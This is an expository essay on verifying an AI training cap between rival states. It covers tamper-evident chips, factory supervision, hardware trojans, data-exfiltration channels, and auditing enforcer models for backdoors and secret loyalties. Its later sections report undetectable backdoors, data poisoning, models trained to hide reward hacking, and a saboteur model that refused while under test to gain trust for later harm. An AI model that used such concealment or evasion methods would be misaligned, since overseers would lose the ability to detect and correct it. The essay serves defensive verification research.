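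Some treaties can do without the fuses. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) argue that an agreement based on reports needs only an enclosure that shows signs of damage, because inspectors would notice if a host had opened thousands of them. An agreement that restricts future computing needs an enclosure that disables the chip, because a host that had decided to break the agreement openly would not care what inspectors noticed.

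It is uncertain how well any enclosure would resist a state. In April 2025, according to Petrie and Aarne, IBM and Private Machines were selling four devices with the highest rating under an American government standard for physical protection. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although somebody had broken an older IBM device. Engineers would have to adapt such enclosures to AI chips, which give off a lot of heat. People with physical access have defeated commercial secure enclaves, the protected areas in ordinary processors that do a similar job today. The security of these enclaves also depends on the manufacturer being honest, according to *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024), and rivals can't assume that about each other.

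*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of independent security blocks inside each AI chip, each of which checks for a valid licence. An attacker would have to disable thousands of small circuits instead of one. This helps a monitor that fears cheating but does little for a host that fears being controlled. If the blocks are copies of one design, any flaw in it will be in all of them.

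Building the guard into new AI chips would also take years. Petrie and Aarne estimated that manufacturers would need one to four years to add it to all the leading designs. Older, unguarded chips would then remain useful for the most advanced models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Adding a device to existing chips would be faster. For example, engineers could replace a chip's network card with one that contains a guarantee processor. But an added part may be easier for an attacker to disconnect than one inside the chip.

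### Three routes to a design that both sides accept

Rivals might save time and money by vetting an existing security chip, but Aarne and Petrie think most commercial designs would disappoint them. Manufacturers hurry to beat their competitors, plan for weaker attackers than states, and combine the security functions with other, secret circuits. Open designs such as OpenTitan, a security chip whose plans anyone can read, avoid many of these problems, but people who see only the finished plans may miss a subtle weakness that a designer added on purpose. Aarne and Petrie give the example of two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG, which the NSA may have deliberately weakened. A similar weakness in a physical enclosure might be even harder to spot, because the science of physical protection is less mature than cryptography.

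Alternatively, the two sides could design something new together and justify every choice to each other. If the American engineers couldn't explain why they preferred one circuit to another, the Chinese engineers could insist on the other. Aarne and Petrie consider this most useful for the enclosure, since engineers can sometimes prove mathematically that a processor's logic is correct but can't do the same for a metal enclosure. This route fails if one side knows much more than the other, because the better-informed engineers could convincingly justify a choice whose weakness only they understand. It is also slow, as the eight years of work on the AVNG showed.

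If the rivals can't work together that closely, each could supply a guarantee processor built to the same specification. Every AI chip would carry both, and the device would lock unless their outputs matched. If a hidden circuit in the American processor reported a false count, the Chinese processor would still report the true one, and the device would lock. Third countries could also rely on the device, as long as the two suppliers did not collude. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the extra parts might raise the cost of the security hardware from about 5 per cent of the chip's cost to about 10 per cent.

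But something has to compare the two outputs, and both sides have to trust the enclosure around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, with each bloc making its own. If the device locks whenever the processors disagree, either supplier could use its processor to stop the chip. The Chinese processor, for example, could stop an American chip by producing one wrong answer. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a single compromised processor could sabotage a chip like this. They also describe a version with three processors, in which any two can outvote the other, but the rival blocs would then have to agree on who makes the third processor, and its maker would have the deciding vote.

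If the blocs swapped enclosures, so that each bloc's enclosures protected its rival's chips, both would have a good reason to build them well. They could not safely swap guarantee processors, however. Aarne and Petrie expect rivals to develop each component differently. For example, the rivals might adapt an existing open design for the processor and its software, and develop the enclosure together from scratch.

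### Watching the factory

A trusted design is useful only if the factory builds what the drawings show. NIST, the American standards agency, points out that most chip companies no longer have factories and rely on foreign ones. A state that buys chips from these companies therefore depends on people it can't supervise.

*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) examines how an attacker could corrupt a chip at each stage from design to manufacture. A company that sells ready-made circuit designs could hide something in one. A factory could alter the chemical make-up of a few transistors, and whoever assembles the finished product could put a different piece of silicon in the case. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) cites these attacks and notes that no later update can repair a chip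 corrupted in any of these ways.

To prevent such changes, Aarne and Petrie propose supervising production. Representatives of an international body would have to authorise any change to the design that the factory's machines produce. Cameras would record the work, and each major bloc would keep at least one person on site. Finished processors would go in tamper-evident packaging to randomly chosen testing facilities that the manufacturer did not run. Each customer would receive a random mixture of devices, so that an attacker who had corrupted one batch could not arrange to buy it.

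Finally, examiners would randomly sample perhaps one in every 1,000 finished devices. They would feed each one unexpected inputs, check that it disables itself when somebody tampers with it, and photograph the circuits of at least some of the chips in great detail. The chance that such a sample misses all of *n* bad devices is 0.999^*n*. With 1,000 bad devices, this is 37 per cent, so the sample would include at least one of them 63 per cent of the time.

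Whether that is good enough depends on what the attacker wants. If a state tried to hide a forbidden training run on 10,000 chips, the sampling would almost certainly catch at least one of them, but a state with 100 bad devices would escape detection nine times out of ten. Aarne and Petrie point out that an attacker who wants to copy a powerful model out of the protected system may need only one bad device.

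Supervision has to continue after delivery, because the owner of a data centre has years to tamper with the chips. Aarne and Petrie propose a register of chips and random inspections to check that each chip is where it should be and undamaged. The devices could also log when they are switched off, so inspectors could ask the owner to explain any gaps.

### What a microscope can miss

The 63 per cent figure assumes that examiners recognise every bad device they receive. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues measured how well examiners can do this. One team added or replaced logic cells, the small standard circuits from which engineers assemble a chip, to create ten mismatches between each of four real chips and its design file. The other team photographed the chips from the back with an electron microscope and used software to compare the images with the files. The chips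 came from four manufacturing generations, which engineers name by a length in nanometres, with smaller numbers for newer and finer circuits.

| Generation | Logic cells in the chip | Changes found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes. Photographing each chip took one to just over two days, and the comparison took a few more hours. All three misses were cells that replaced other cells in the newest chip. But the first team had placed its changes at random, whereas a real attacker would look for the changes that are hardest to see.

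Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, used the same images to find out what such an attacker could do. Their improved software missed none of the original changes. They then compared every pair of cells with the same width but different functions, and could tell the cells apart in most pairs. But five pairs in the 28-nanometre chip had identical patterns of visible connections, as did one pair in each of the 90- and 40-nanometre chips.

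The members of these pairs often do opposite things. For example, an inverter turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1, while a buffer passes the signal on unchanged. Dorschel and colleagues swapped just two such cells in the plans for the 28-nanometre version of a small open processor. The processor then gave every program the highest level of access, which would let any program read secret keys. They did not manufacture the altered chip, but they had images of nearly all the cells it would contain, and the swapped cells looked the same as the originals. In a guarantee processor, a swap like this could make a run above the cap look like a run below it.

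If every bad chip contained the same invisible change, careful design would help but opening more chips would not. Engineers can identify the lookalike cells and build the chip without them, which Dorschel and colleagues expect to have very little effect on its size or speed. Two rivals designing a guarantee processor could ban such cells from the start. They could also have it made in an older factory, whose larger circuits are generally easier to examine, since the processor doesn't need to be as fast as the AI chip it guards.

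A ban on lookalike cells stops only an attacker who swaps one standard cell for another. A dishonest factory can also alter the impurities in a transistor, which determine its electrical behaviour, without changing its shape. Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues studied such attacks in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans*. Some microscope techniques can reveal these impurities, but Dorschel and colleagues expect applying them to a whole chip to be expensive and difficult. Dorschel and colleagues did not try electrical tests, which might expose some of the changes that microscopes miss. When Becker and colleagues wrote in 2013, nobody had reported a hardware trojan, as engineers call such a hidden change, outside the laboratory.

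Ilhan and colleagues reviewed the available countermeasures and concluded that no single technique is sufficient. They recommend several layers of protection, with the strictest checks for the chips whose corruption would do the most harm, which would surely include a guarantee processor. They also propose neutral verification authorities, and ways for factories to share evidence about their work without revealing trade secrets. Given the Crypto AG case, rivals would have to investigate the authority as carefully as the chips.

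### Following a packet out of a data centre

Cankaya and colleagues propose a device that needs no processor trusted by both sides. Their Secure Gateway Device would sit on every cable between an AI data centre and the outside world and give the monitor a hash of the data that passes through. A hash is a short number calculated from data. Any change to the data produces a different hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data. The host keeps the data, and the monitor can later pick any hash and require the host to produce the matching data in a secure facility. The host can't replace an embarrassing record with an innocent one, because the hash wouldn't match. The facility then repeats the computation that the host declared and checks whether it gives the same result.

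Suppose a packet, a small unit of internet traffic, is about to leave the data centre in Texas carrying part of a chatbot's answer. The Americans are the hosts and the Chinese are the monitors.

Every packet begins with a header of delivery information, and a few of its entries have to be unpredictable for security reasons. If the Americans chose these entries, they could use them to smuggle out data, just as the Soviet sensor packages could have hidden a silo's address in their signatures. The two sides therefore prepare random numbers for these entries together before the packet arrives. Each side's machine chooses a number and commits to it so that it can't be changed later, and then both machines reveal their numbers. The device compares the two numbers bit by bit and writes 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. If the American number is 0110 and the Chinese number is 1011, the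 result is 1101. Neither side can steer the result alone, because it is unpredictable as long as at least one side chose randomly.

When the packet arrives, a part called the active warden overwrites the free entries in the header with these numbers and sets any unused space to zero. It also holds the packet briefly and releases it on a fixed schedule, so that the Americans can't send a coded message by varying the gaps between packets.

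The packet's contents then go through a processor that calculates the hash. The Chinese have to rely on this processor, while the Americans have to worry that it will send Beijing more than hashes. To address the American worry, a passive optical splitter, which contains no electronics that anyone could reprogram, divides the light in a glass fibre into two beams. One beam carries the hashes towards the Chinese, and the other gives the Americans a copy to compare with their own calculation. An American-controlled part also evens out the timing of the hashes, and another splitter lets the Chinese check that this part has not altered them. Each side can therefore watch the equipment it distrusts but cannot interfere with it.

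The monitor need only check a random sample of the records. If the host has misreported a fraction *f* of all records and the monitor checks *k*, the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*k*. With 0.1 per cent misreported and 3,200 checks, the chance is 96 per cent. That figure does not depend on the total amount of traffic, so even an enormous data centre needs no more checks than a small one. But a host that needed to falsify only one record in a million would have less than a 1 per cent chance of being caught by the same 3,200 checks.

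The largest remaining leak is in the chatbot's answers. Small rounding differences mean that a repeated computation may not produce exactly the same words, so the checks have to tolerate some deviation. A host can exploit this to hide about 0.1 bits in each token, the word fragment a model produces at each step. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips producing 2,000 tokens a second each could leak 40 megabits a second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. This is the worst case, in which every chip is fully occupied and the host controls every answer. The leak would shrink if models gave exactly repeatable answers, and the Chinese company DeepSeek published software in 2026 that achieves this, reportedly with little loss of speed. A host could also leak data by pretending that its hardware had failed in the middle of answers, but only about 1,000 bits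 a day.

The device also depends on other safeguards. Somebody has to make sure that the data centre cannot communicate any other way, such as by radio or through the power lines. The facility that repeats the computations needs its own protection, and both sides must trust whatever checks those computations against the treaty. The device would also not detect a forbidden training run inside the building until the host tried to send out the results. Cankaya and colleagues had run only a software simulation by 2026, although they expected a small team could build a demonstration model within months.

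### Measuring warheads without modern processors

Nuclear arms control researchers have gone further in seeking simple equipment. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, built an information barrier from an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s. Its processor, the 6502, dates from the 1970s and has about 4,200 transistors, compared with billions in a modern processor, so it has little room for a hidden switch. Enthusiasts have photographed the whole chip, drawn its complete circuit diagram and rebuilt it from separate transistors, so both sides could learn what every part does. It is also implausible that its makers planted a flaw 40 years ago to defeat an inspection system nobody had yet designed.

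The instrument compares an item with a reference object that both sides accept as genuine. A detector records 262,144 gamma rays from each, which takes two to three minutes, and the computer sorts them into twelve bands by energy. It then calculates

χ² = Σ (*M* − *T*)² ÷ *T*,

where *T* is the count in a band for the reference object, *M* is the count for the item, and Σ means that the computer adds up the results for all twelve bands. If a band has 10,000 counts for the reference and 10,200 for the item, it adds 200² ÷ 10,000 = 4 to the total. The parties agree in advance on how large a total they will accept. In tests with small radioactive sources, the prototype detected subtle differences.

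The computer still has weak points. It has to store the reference measurements, which would be secret if they came from a warhead. The cards that connect the detector also contain more modern parts, including a commercial power module, which Kütt and Glaser say engineers could replace with simpler components. A company still makes the 6502, so inspectors would have to establish that their chip was an old one.

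The circuit in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) has no processor. It consists of about 500 ordinary components, each large enough for inspectors to X-ray or test on a bench. A machine sends a pulse of neutrons through the inspected object towards a detector. Faster neutrons arrive sooner, and each isotope absorbs neutrons of particular energies, so the arrival times reveal what the object contains. The circuit blocks all signals outside time windows that the parties have agreed on, counts the rest, and shows the total on a row of lamps. Only 15 of the components carry the raw signal. The host also puts a uranium foil of undisclosed thickness in the beam, so that even the permitted counts don't reveal the object's true composition.

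In a laboratory test, the instrument distinguished plates of highly enriched uranium from plates of depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake warhead. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that someone could still slip in a doctored component, and they had not worked out how to authenticate the detector, the neutron source and the power supply.

### Comparing warheads without recording a secret

Both of these instruments take in sensitive information and restrict what comes out. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that avoids recording any secret. They adapted the zero-knowledge proof, in which one person convinces another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their method, the statement is that two warheads are identical.

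The host shines neutrons through a warhead onto a set of detectors. Suppose a genuine warhead would let 400 neutrons through to one detector and 700 to its neighbour. Before the exposure, the host secretly loads the first detector with 600 counts and the second with 300, and does the same kind of thing for the rest. If the warhead is genuine, every detector then reads 1,000, and the inspector learns nothing about the warhead's shape. If a fake lets 550 neutrons through to the first detector, that detector will read 1,150 and expose the fraud. Real counts vary by chance, so the host includes matching random variation in the hidden counts so that the scatter reveals nothing.

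A dishonest host could load the detectors to suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the host must prepare two supposedly matching sets of detectors, and the inspector randomly chooses which set to use on a reference warhead and which on the inspected item. If the host has prepared one set for the fake and the other for the reference, the inspector will swap them half the time, and the readings will be wrong. After ten rounds with new sets, the host's chance of escaping detection would be 1 in 1,024. A later experiment, *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), used detectors in which neutrons form bubbles in tiny droplets of liquid, so the measurement needed no electronics.

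The method depends on a reference warhead known to be real. Inspectors might get one by taking the warhead from a randomly chosen missile in service, assuming that a state would not put fakes on its own missiles.

### What an enforcer needs beyond these devices

All three warhead methods test whether an object resembles a reference. An enforcer of the training cap would have no reference, because lawful training runs differ from one another and laboratories keep inventing new kinds. It would also have to follow work on thousands of chips over months, whereas a warhead stays the same during a measurement.

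Old processors are far too slow for that job. Kütt and Glaser's computer needs about 50 microseconds to record one gamma ray, so it can handle at most 20,000 a second. A single fast cable of the kind Cankaya and colleagues consider could carry about 60 million small packets a second. The Apple's program stores a whole measurement in 512 bytes, while the weights of a large AI model take hundreds of billions of bytes.

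Simple equipment could do some of the enforcement. A site with 10,000 chips would use roughly 7 gigawatt-hours of electricity before reaching the cap. A meter and a switch, both simple enough for each side to take apart, could cut the power at that point. But they would also cut off a data centre that had used the same electricity to answer customers' questions, and they would let a country with more energy-efficient chips do more training.

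Deciding what the chips are being used for requires a more capable computer, and probably a trained model. Simple devices could still surround that computer. Splitters could let both sides record everything that goes in and out, jointly generated random numbers could close some channels for hidden messages, and a plain circuit could limit how long the computer may keep a data centre switched off without a human decision. The two governments could then establish which evidence the model received and which verdict it gave, but they would need other methods to find out whether it had judged fairly.

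## Checking that the trained model has no hidden loyalty

Suppose the enforcer of the training cap relies on a trained model to recognise training runs from power and network records. American and Chinese engineers could both have all the model's weights and still not know how it would judge a particular case. An engineer can follow a wire in a circuit to a transistor and explain what the transistor is for. But a model may have billions of weights, which an automatic process adjusted together until the model's answers were right. Most of the weights slightly affect many different judgements, so an inspector can't simply find and delete the ones that favour China.

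Random selection doesn't help either, because every copy of a model has the same weights.

A dishonest engineer could give the model a backdoor, hidden behaviour switched on by a secret trigger. For example, an unusual pattern in a site's power use might make the model classify any run as lawful. The engineer could also give it a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to favour one party, which might affect any close case. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a mild real example, a leading model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *AI Integrity* (2026) lists hostile states, insiders and misaligned AI systems among those who might plant such faults. Insiders, who in a joint project would include the rival's engineers, already have direct access to the training data and equipment.

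### A backdoor that no examiner can find

Some backdoors are so well hidden that an examiner with the complete model could not find them. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves this and gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly sell applicants a way to guarantee approval, such as changing the last few digits of the amount they request.

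In the case of the training cap, an honest model *h* would sort each record *x* into "breach" (+1) or "lawful" (−1). A dishonest trainer delivers a different model, *g*, and keeps a secret key. With the key, the trainer can take any record *x* and work out a slightly different record *x′* for which

*g*(*x′*) = −*g*(*x*).

A laboratory that had the key could carry out a forbidden run, vary its power use by tiny amounts, and get a verdict of "lawful". To everyone else, *g* would seem as accurate as the honest model.

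If examiners can only feed in records and look at the verdicts, the trainer can hide a backdoor in any type of model. The trainer adds a step that looks for a valid digital signature in the fine details of a record and reverses the verdict when it finds one. Nobody without the signing key can produce such a signature, so nobody else can find a record on which the backdoored model gives a different verdict from the original. But an examiner who could read the weights might notice the added step.

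In two simple types of model, a trainer can hide a backdoor that an examiner can't detect in any practical amount of time, even with the weights, the training data and the numbers that training started from. One type combines many randomly chosen waves, and the other is a neural network with a single hidden layer. The trainer uses the agreed data and procedure, but replaces the random starting numbers with ones that only look random. The proofs assume that nobody can quickly solve certain mathematical problems, some of which also protect modern encryption.

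The theorem also undermines a safeguard the governments might demand, a certificate that no small change to a record can reverse a verdict. If the training method allows an undetectable backdoor, no practical test can distinguish a model that deserves the certificate from one where a small change to any record can reverse the verdict.

Goldwasser and colleagues did not prove that a trainer can hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights of a large language model, and they did not rule out removing a backdoor that nobody can find. Their attack on the two simple types of model works only if the trainer controls the random numbers.

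### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) proposes removing backdoors from a model without first checking whether it has any.

They illustrate it with a program that does arithmetic but gives wrong answers for a random 15 per cent of inputs. Suppose its numbers wrap round at 1,000, and the user wants to calculate 370 + 450, which might be one of the bad inputs. The user picks a random number, say 700. The program calculates 370 + 700, which wraps round to 70, and 450 − 700, which wraps round to 750. It then adds 70 and 750 to get 820, the right answer. All three steps are correct about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common result, it will almost certainly be right.

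The method splits one addition into other, random additions, so the user never has to find out which inputs are bad, and someone who had rigged the program to fail on 370 + 450 could not have predicted the additions it would receive instead. Goldwasser and colleagues proved similar results for problems whose true answers nearly follow a linear formula, a polynomial or a simple rule such as a shallow decision tree, which reaches an answer through a few yes-or-no questions. They also showed that no such method can work for every kind of problem.

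Adding up operations and comparing the total with a cap is simple enough for an ordinary program to do without a trained model. Recognising a training run from power and network records is much harder, and nobody has shown that it can be split up in this way.

### What detectors find in practice

Detectors find many ordinary backdoors. IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, started a programme called TrojAI in 2020 to look for backdoors in finished models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its teams' two main methods. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when examiners have clean ones for comparison, but is much less effective on large models. Trigger inversion tries to reconstruct the input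 that sets off the backdoor. It takes far more computation but was arguably more successful, especially as the models grew. The report calls traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models. The teams also found no way to remove a backdoor and be certain that the model was clean.

Some detectors also depended on a reliable backdoor. Four had perfect scores on language models whose triggers worked more than 95 per cent of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, their results varied widely, and the worst did about as well as guessing. An unreliable trigger wouldn't hide a month-long training run from an enforcer that checks every hour, because the trigger would have to work about 700 times in a row. But it could cause an occasional false alarm against a rival.

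Newer detectors have done well against attackers who don't know about them. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a Microsoft scanner identified 36 of 41 backdoored language models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) used only the weights to find part of the trigger phrase in all 14 small models with ordinary backdoors. Khilar then played an attacker who knew how the method worked, and the method failed on all 16 new models. Two governments that agreed on a set of tests would also know how those tests worked.

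These detectors also look for a trigger, and a secret loyalty may not have one. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a test of a trigger scanner on 18 models that researchers had poisoned to give biased answers across a whole task, with no trigger. The scanner extracted fragments of the biased content from every model but flagged none of the models. Its median score was slightly lower for the poisoned models than for clean ones.

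### Looking for a loyalty by asking questions

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained a secret loyalty into three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to see whether auditors could find it. The models learned to encourage extreme acts in support of one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that could help that politician. The loyalty appeared in about 70 per cent of the conversations meant to trigger it, and in at most 1 per cent of conversations about a different politician.

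The auditors could question the models but not see inside them. They used five techniques and collected 30 answers with each. They found nothing when they knew only that a model might have a secret loyalty, or when they also knew which kind of user would trigger it. When they knew the politician's name, up to 17 per cent of the answers revealed the loyalty, depending on the model and the technique.

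Two rivals would already have a name to test, because each would suspect the model of favouring the other. Seventeen per cent is only 5 answers out of 30, but the original Qwen models gave no revealing answers, so even a few would be a warning. Auditors might not see even a few, however. When Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with many more ordinary ones during training, no technique produced more than one revealing answer in 30. They also checked suspicious answers by hand against a description of the loyalty, which real auditors wouldn't have.

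### Auditing games

In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden objective and ask people who don't know the objective to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran one in 2025 with four human teams, and that three of them succeeded. The model had learned to exploit flaws in a reward model, a program that scores a chatbot's answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so.

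Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, recreated this model from Llama 3.3, whose weights are public. They trained it on documents describing about 50 flaws, such as a preference for answers that recommend films, rewarded it for exploiting most of them, and then trained it not to admit doing so. An automated interrogator could get the model to confess before that last stage, but almost never afterwards. Two less direct techniques had revealed something in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of attempts on Anthropic's original model, but both failed on the recreated model.

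Looking inside the model was more promising. The researchers found an internal signal that became active when the model exploited a flaw and when it read the documents describing the flaws. They didn't test whether auditors who saw this signal would have understood what it meant.

*AuditBench* uses an AI agent as the auditor, so researchers can repeat the audit as often as they like. It includes 56 models with 14 hidden behaviours, one of which is a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The agent could make ten guesses about each model. It guessed correctly in 35.5 per cent of attempts when it could only chat with the model, and in 58 per cent with the best tool, which gave the model many pieces of text to continue. Tools for looking inside the models improved the results for some and worsened them for others.

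The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the researchers had trained each model, averaging 51 per cent on the easiest group of models and 22 per cent on the hardest. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, so an agent using a stronger model would probably do better. But a rival that wanted to hide a loyalty could choose the training method that was hardest to audit.

In January 2026 Anthropic tested the audit it runs before releasing a new model, using three models trained to sabotage the company's own work and two harmless ones (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, 2026). An auditing agent produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher with two hours to study the results identified all five models correctly. The agent's own reports and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent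 had recorded clear evidence against the other two but lost it when summarising thousands of conversations. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide, so a model with a well-hidden loyalty would be harder to catch.

### Models that notice the test

In one of these test conversations, an employee ordered a saboteur to release another AI model without permission. In its private reasoning, the saboteur mentioned its goal of sabotaging Anthropic, considered whether the situation was a test, and noted that refusing might earn it more trust and more freedom to cause harm later. It refused. Anyone who saw only the refusal would have thought the saboteur was behaving well.

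An enforcer that reasoned this way could pass every test the two governments gave it before deploying it. The governments could make the tests harder to recognise by using real records from data centres. They could also read the model's reasoning, as the auditors did here, but a model better trained in concealment might not write down its real motives.

Training an enforcer to be fair may not make it fair in situations unlike those it was trained on. The saboteurs had learned from records of Anthropic's internal work. They also sabotaged other work for the company, but they sabotaged other companies' coding tasks much less and hardly sabotaged anything else. Similarly, a model that learned to treat the two countries alike in a few hundred sample disputes might still treat them differently in a kind of dispute that its trainers had not thought of.

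Training against bad behaviour can also make it harder to see. Lamerton and Roger cite an earlier experiment in which backdoors survived safety training. Training a model on attempts to provoke the bad behaviour could hide a backdoor instead of removing it. In *AuditBench*, models trained not to confess their hidden behaviours confessed much less often but kept the behaviours.

### Poisoned data

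An attacker can plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data, without access to the model's weights. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion weights on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens of text. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and that number stayed nearly the same as the models and datasets grew.

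If each document has 1,000 tokens, the largest dataset contains 260 million documents, and fewer than one in a million of them is poisoned. Inspectors who read a million documents at random would have a 62 per cent chance of seeing at least one poisoned document, and would then have to recognise it.

A hidden loyalty seems to need far more training data than a simple trigger. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, a simple trigger worked every time after about 900 training examples, whereas the loyalty took about 60,000 conversations. That much poisoned data is easier to find. The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate random samples of 100 conversations for signs of trouble. When 12.5 per cent of the training data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating came from the poisoned part. At 3.1 per cent, one of the three with the highest rating did, which would still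 be enough to start an investigation.

Inspectors may also miss poisoned data because it looks harmless. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments from 2025 in which researchers told one model that it was obsessed with cats, had it continue lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model sometimes chose cats. The effect appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and in two smaller open models. The 2026 paper attributes it to LoRA, a training method that saves computation by adjusting a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, a model that the two sides trained from scratch by ordinary methods might be safe from the effect.

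Until researchers settle this, the two governments would be wise to exclude text written by either side's models from the training data. That would be a significant loss, since laboratories often train on such text.

Kaneko (2026) proved a more encouraging result in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*. Attackers who can choose only the labels in the training data, which mark the examples that should set off the backdoor, can't hide a trigger as securely as encryption would. If a model can learn to recognise the trigger from the attacker's examples, an examiner with the same number of labelled examples can repeat the training and learn to recognise it too. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, no backdoor both worked for the attacker and stayed hidden from the examiner.

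But inspectors who have never seen an attack have no examples of the trigger. The proof also doesn't apply to attackers who can choose the random numbers, edit the weights directly or design the training texts around a secret key.

### Training the model together

The two governments could take most of these opportunities away by training the model together from scratch. They could proceed as follows:

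1. The two sides agree on every document in the training data and fix the collection with a hash.
2. They agree on the training program, and each side compiles it with its own tools.
3. They generate random numbers together, by the method that protects the Secure Gateway Device, and use them to set the model's starting weights and the order of the documents.
4. During training, which changes the weights in many small steps, the computers regularly save a checkpoint, a complete record of the weights and everything else they need to continue from that point. Both sides receive a hash of each checkpoint.
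5. A random draw then picks segments of the run for checking. Each side starts from the checkpoint at the beginning of a segment, repeats the steps on its own machines, and compares its result with the checkpoint at the end.
6. Both sides confirm that the weights in the enforcer match the final checkpoint.

The fourth and fifth steps resemble *SciCheck* (2026), a method for scientists to prove that they carried out a training run. The draw of segments to check must depend on random numbers generated after the trainer has committed to the checkpoints. Otherwise the trainer could predict which segments will be checked and tamper with the others.

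The joint random numbers prevent the attack on models whose weights an examiner can read, because that attack works only if the trainer chooses the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues suggested this remedy themselves. Recomputation will expose other changes, such as an unlisted document, a different program or a direct edit to the weights, if they fall in a segment that somebody checks. But the two sides can't save money by starting from an existing model, because its weights would come from a run they hadn't checked.

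Suppose the run has 10,000 segments and a side recomputes 100 of them. If somebody has tampered with 500 segments, the side has a 99 per cent chance of checking at least one of them. With 100 bad segments, the chance falls to about 63 per cent, and with one it falls to 1 per cent. Someone who edits the weights directly needs to tamper with only one segment, so rivals should recompute the whole run if they can.

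### What recomputation costs

Training a language model takes roughly six operations for each parameter and each token. A thousand H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10^14 operations a second, could repeat a whole run in the following times:

| Model | Operations | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 1.2 × 10^20 | 5 minutes |
| 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 2 × 10^22 | 14 hours |
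| A model at the training cap | 10^25 | 290 days |

Two great powers could therefore recompute every training step of a model with 13 billion parameters. Each could even do the whole training run on its own computers. If those computers did exactly the same arithmetic, both powers would get identical weights, and neither would have to trust the other's machines. For a model at the cap, each would have to run 10,000 chips for a month or check only a sample of the steps.

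An exact match is difficult because computers round their results as they go. Adding the same numbers in a different order gives a slightly different total, and fast training systems don't keep the order fixed. *OVIG* (2026), another method for checking training runs, allows for small differences between machines that arise without cheating, as *SciCheck* does. These differences might be larger if the Americans and the Chinese used different chips.

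An attacker could try to hide a small push within the permitted difference in every segment. If these effects simply added up, 10,000 pushes in the same direction would move the weights 10,000 times as far as one push. The same number of random rounding errors would mostly cancel out and move them only about 100 times as far as one error. Checkers who measure only how far apart the two results are can't tell a push from an error. *OVIG* compares the corrections that the machines calculate during a segment, which should reveal more. The two sides could also fix the order of every calculation and accept slower training.

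Methods that need less computation are in development. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines short fingerprints of a model's behaviour with occasional recomputation. In tests on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters, the method added little work for the trainer. It can also confirm whether a particular document was in the training data. Mathematical proofs of correct training could one day make recomputation unnecessary, but *OVIG* describes them as still needing too much computation for routine use on large models.

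If a large run takes place in only one country, the other country also needs evidence that the records match the actual run. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that individual chips occasionally save signed snapshots of their memory. A data centre that both sides trust could then repeat parts of the declared run and check whether the results match the snapshots. The paper estimates that the snapshots would take one to five years to develop.

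### What joint training leaves open

If both sides agree on bad data or a faulty program, they will both reproduce the fault and their results will match. The 250 poisoned documents are dangerous only if they are in the collection before both sides approve it. As with chips, the side with more expertise could also talk the other into a harmful choice. Goldwasser and colleagues consider it much harder to guard against a trainer who supplies expertise than against one who supplies only computing power.

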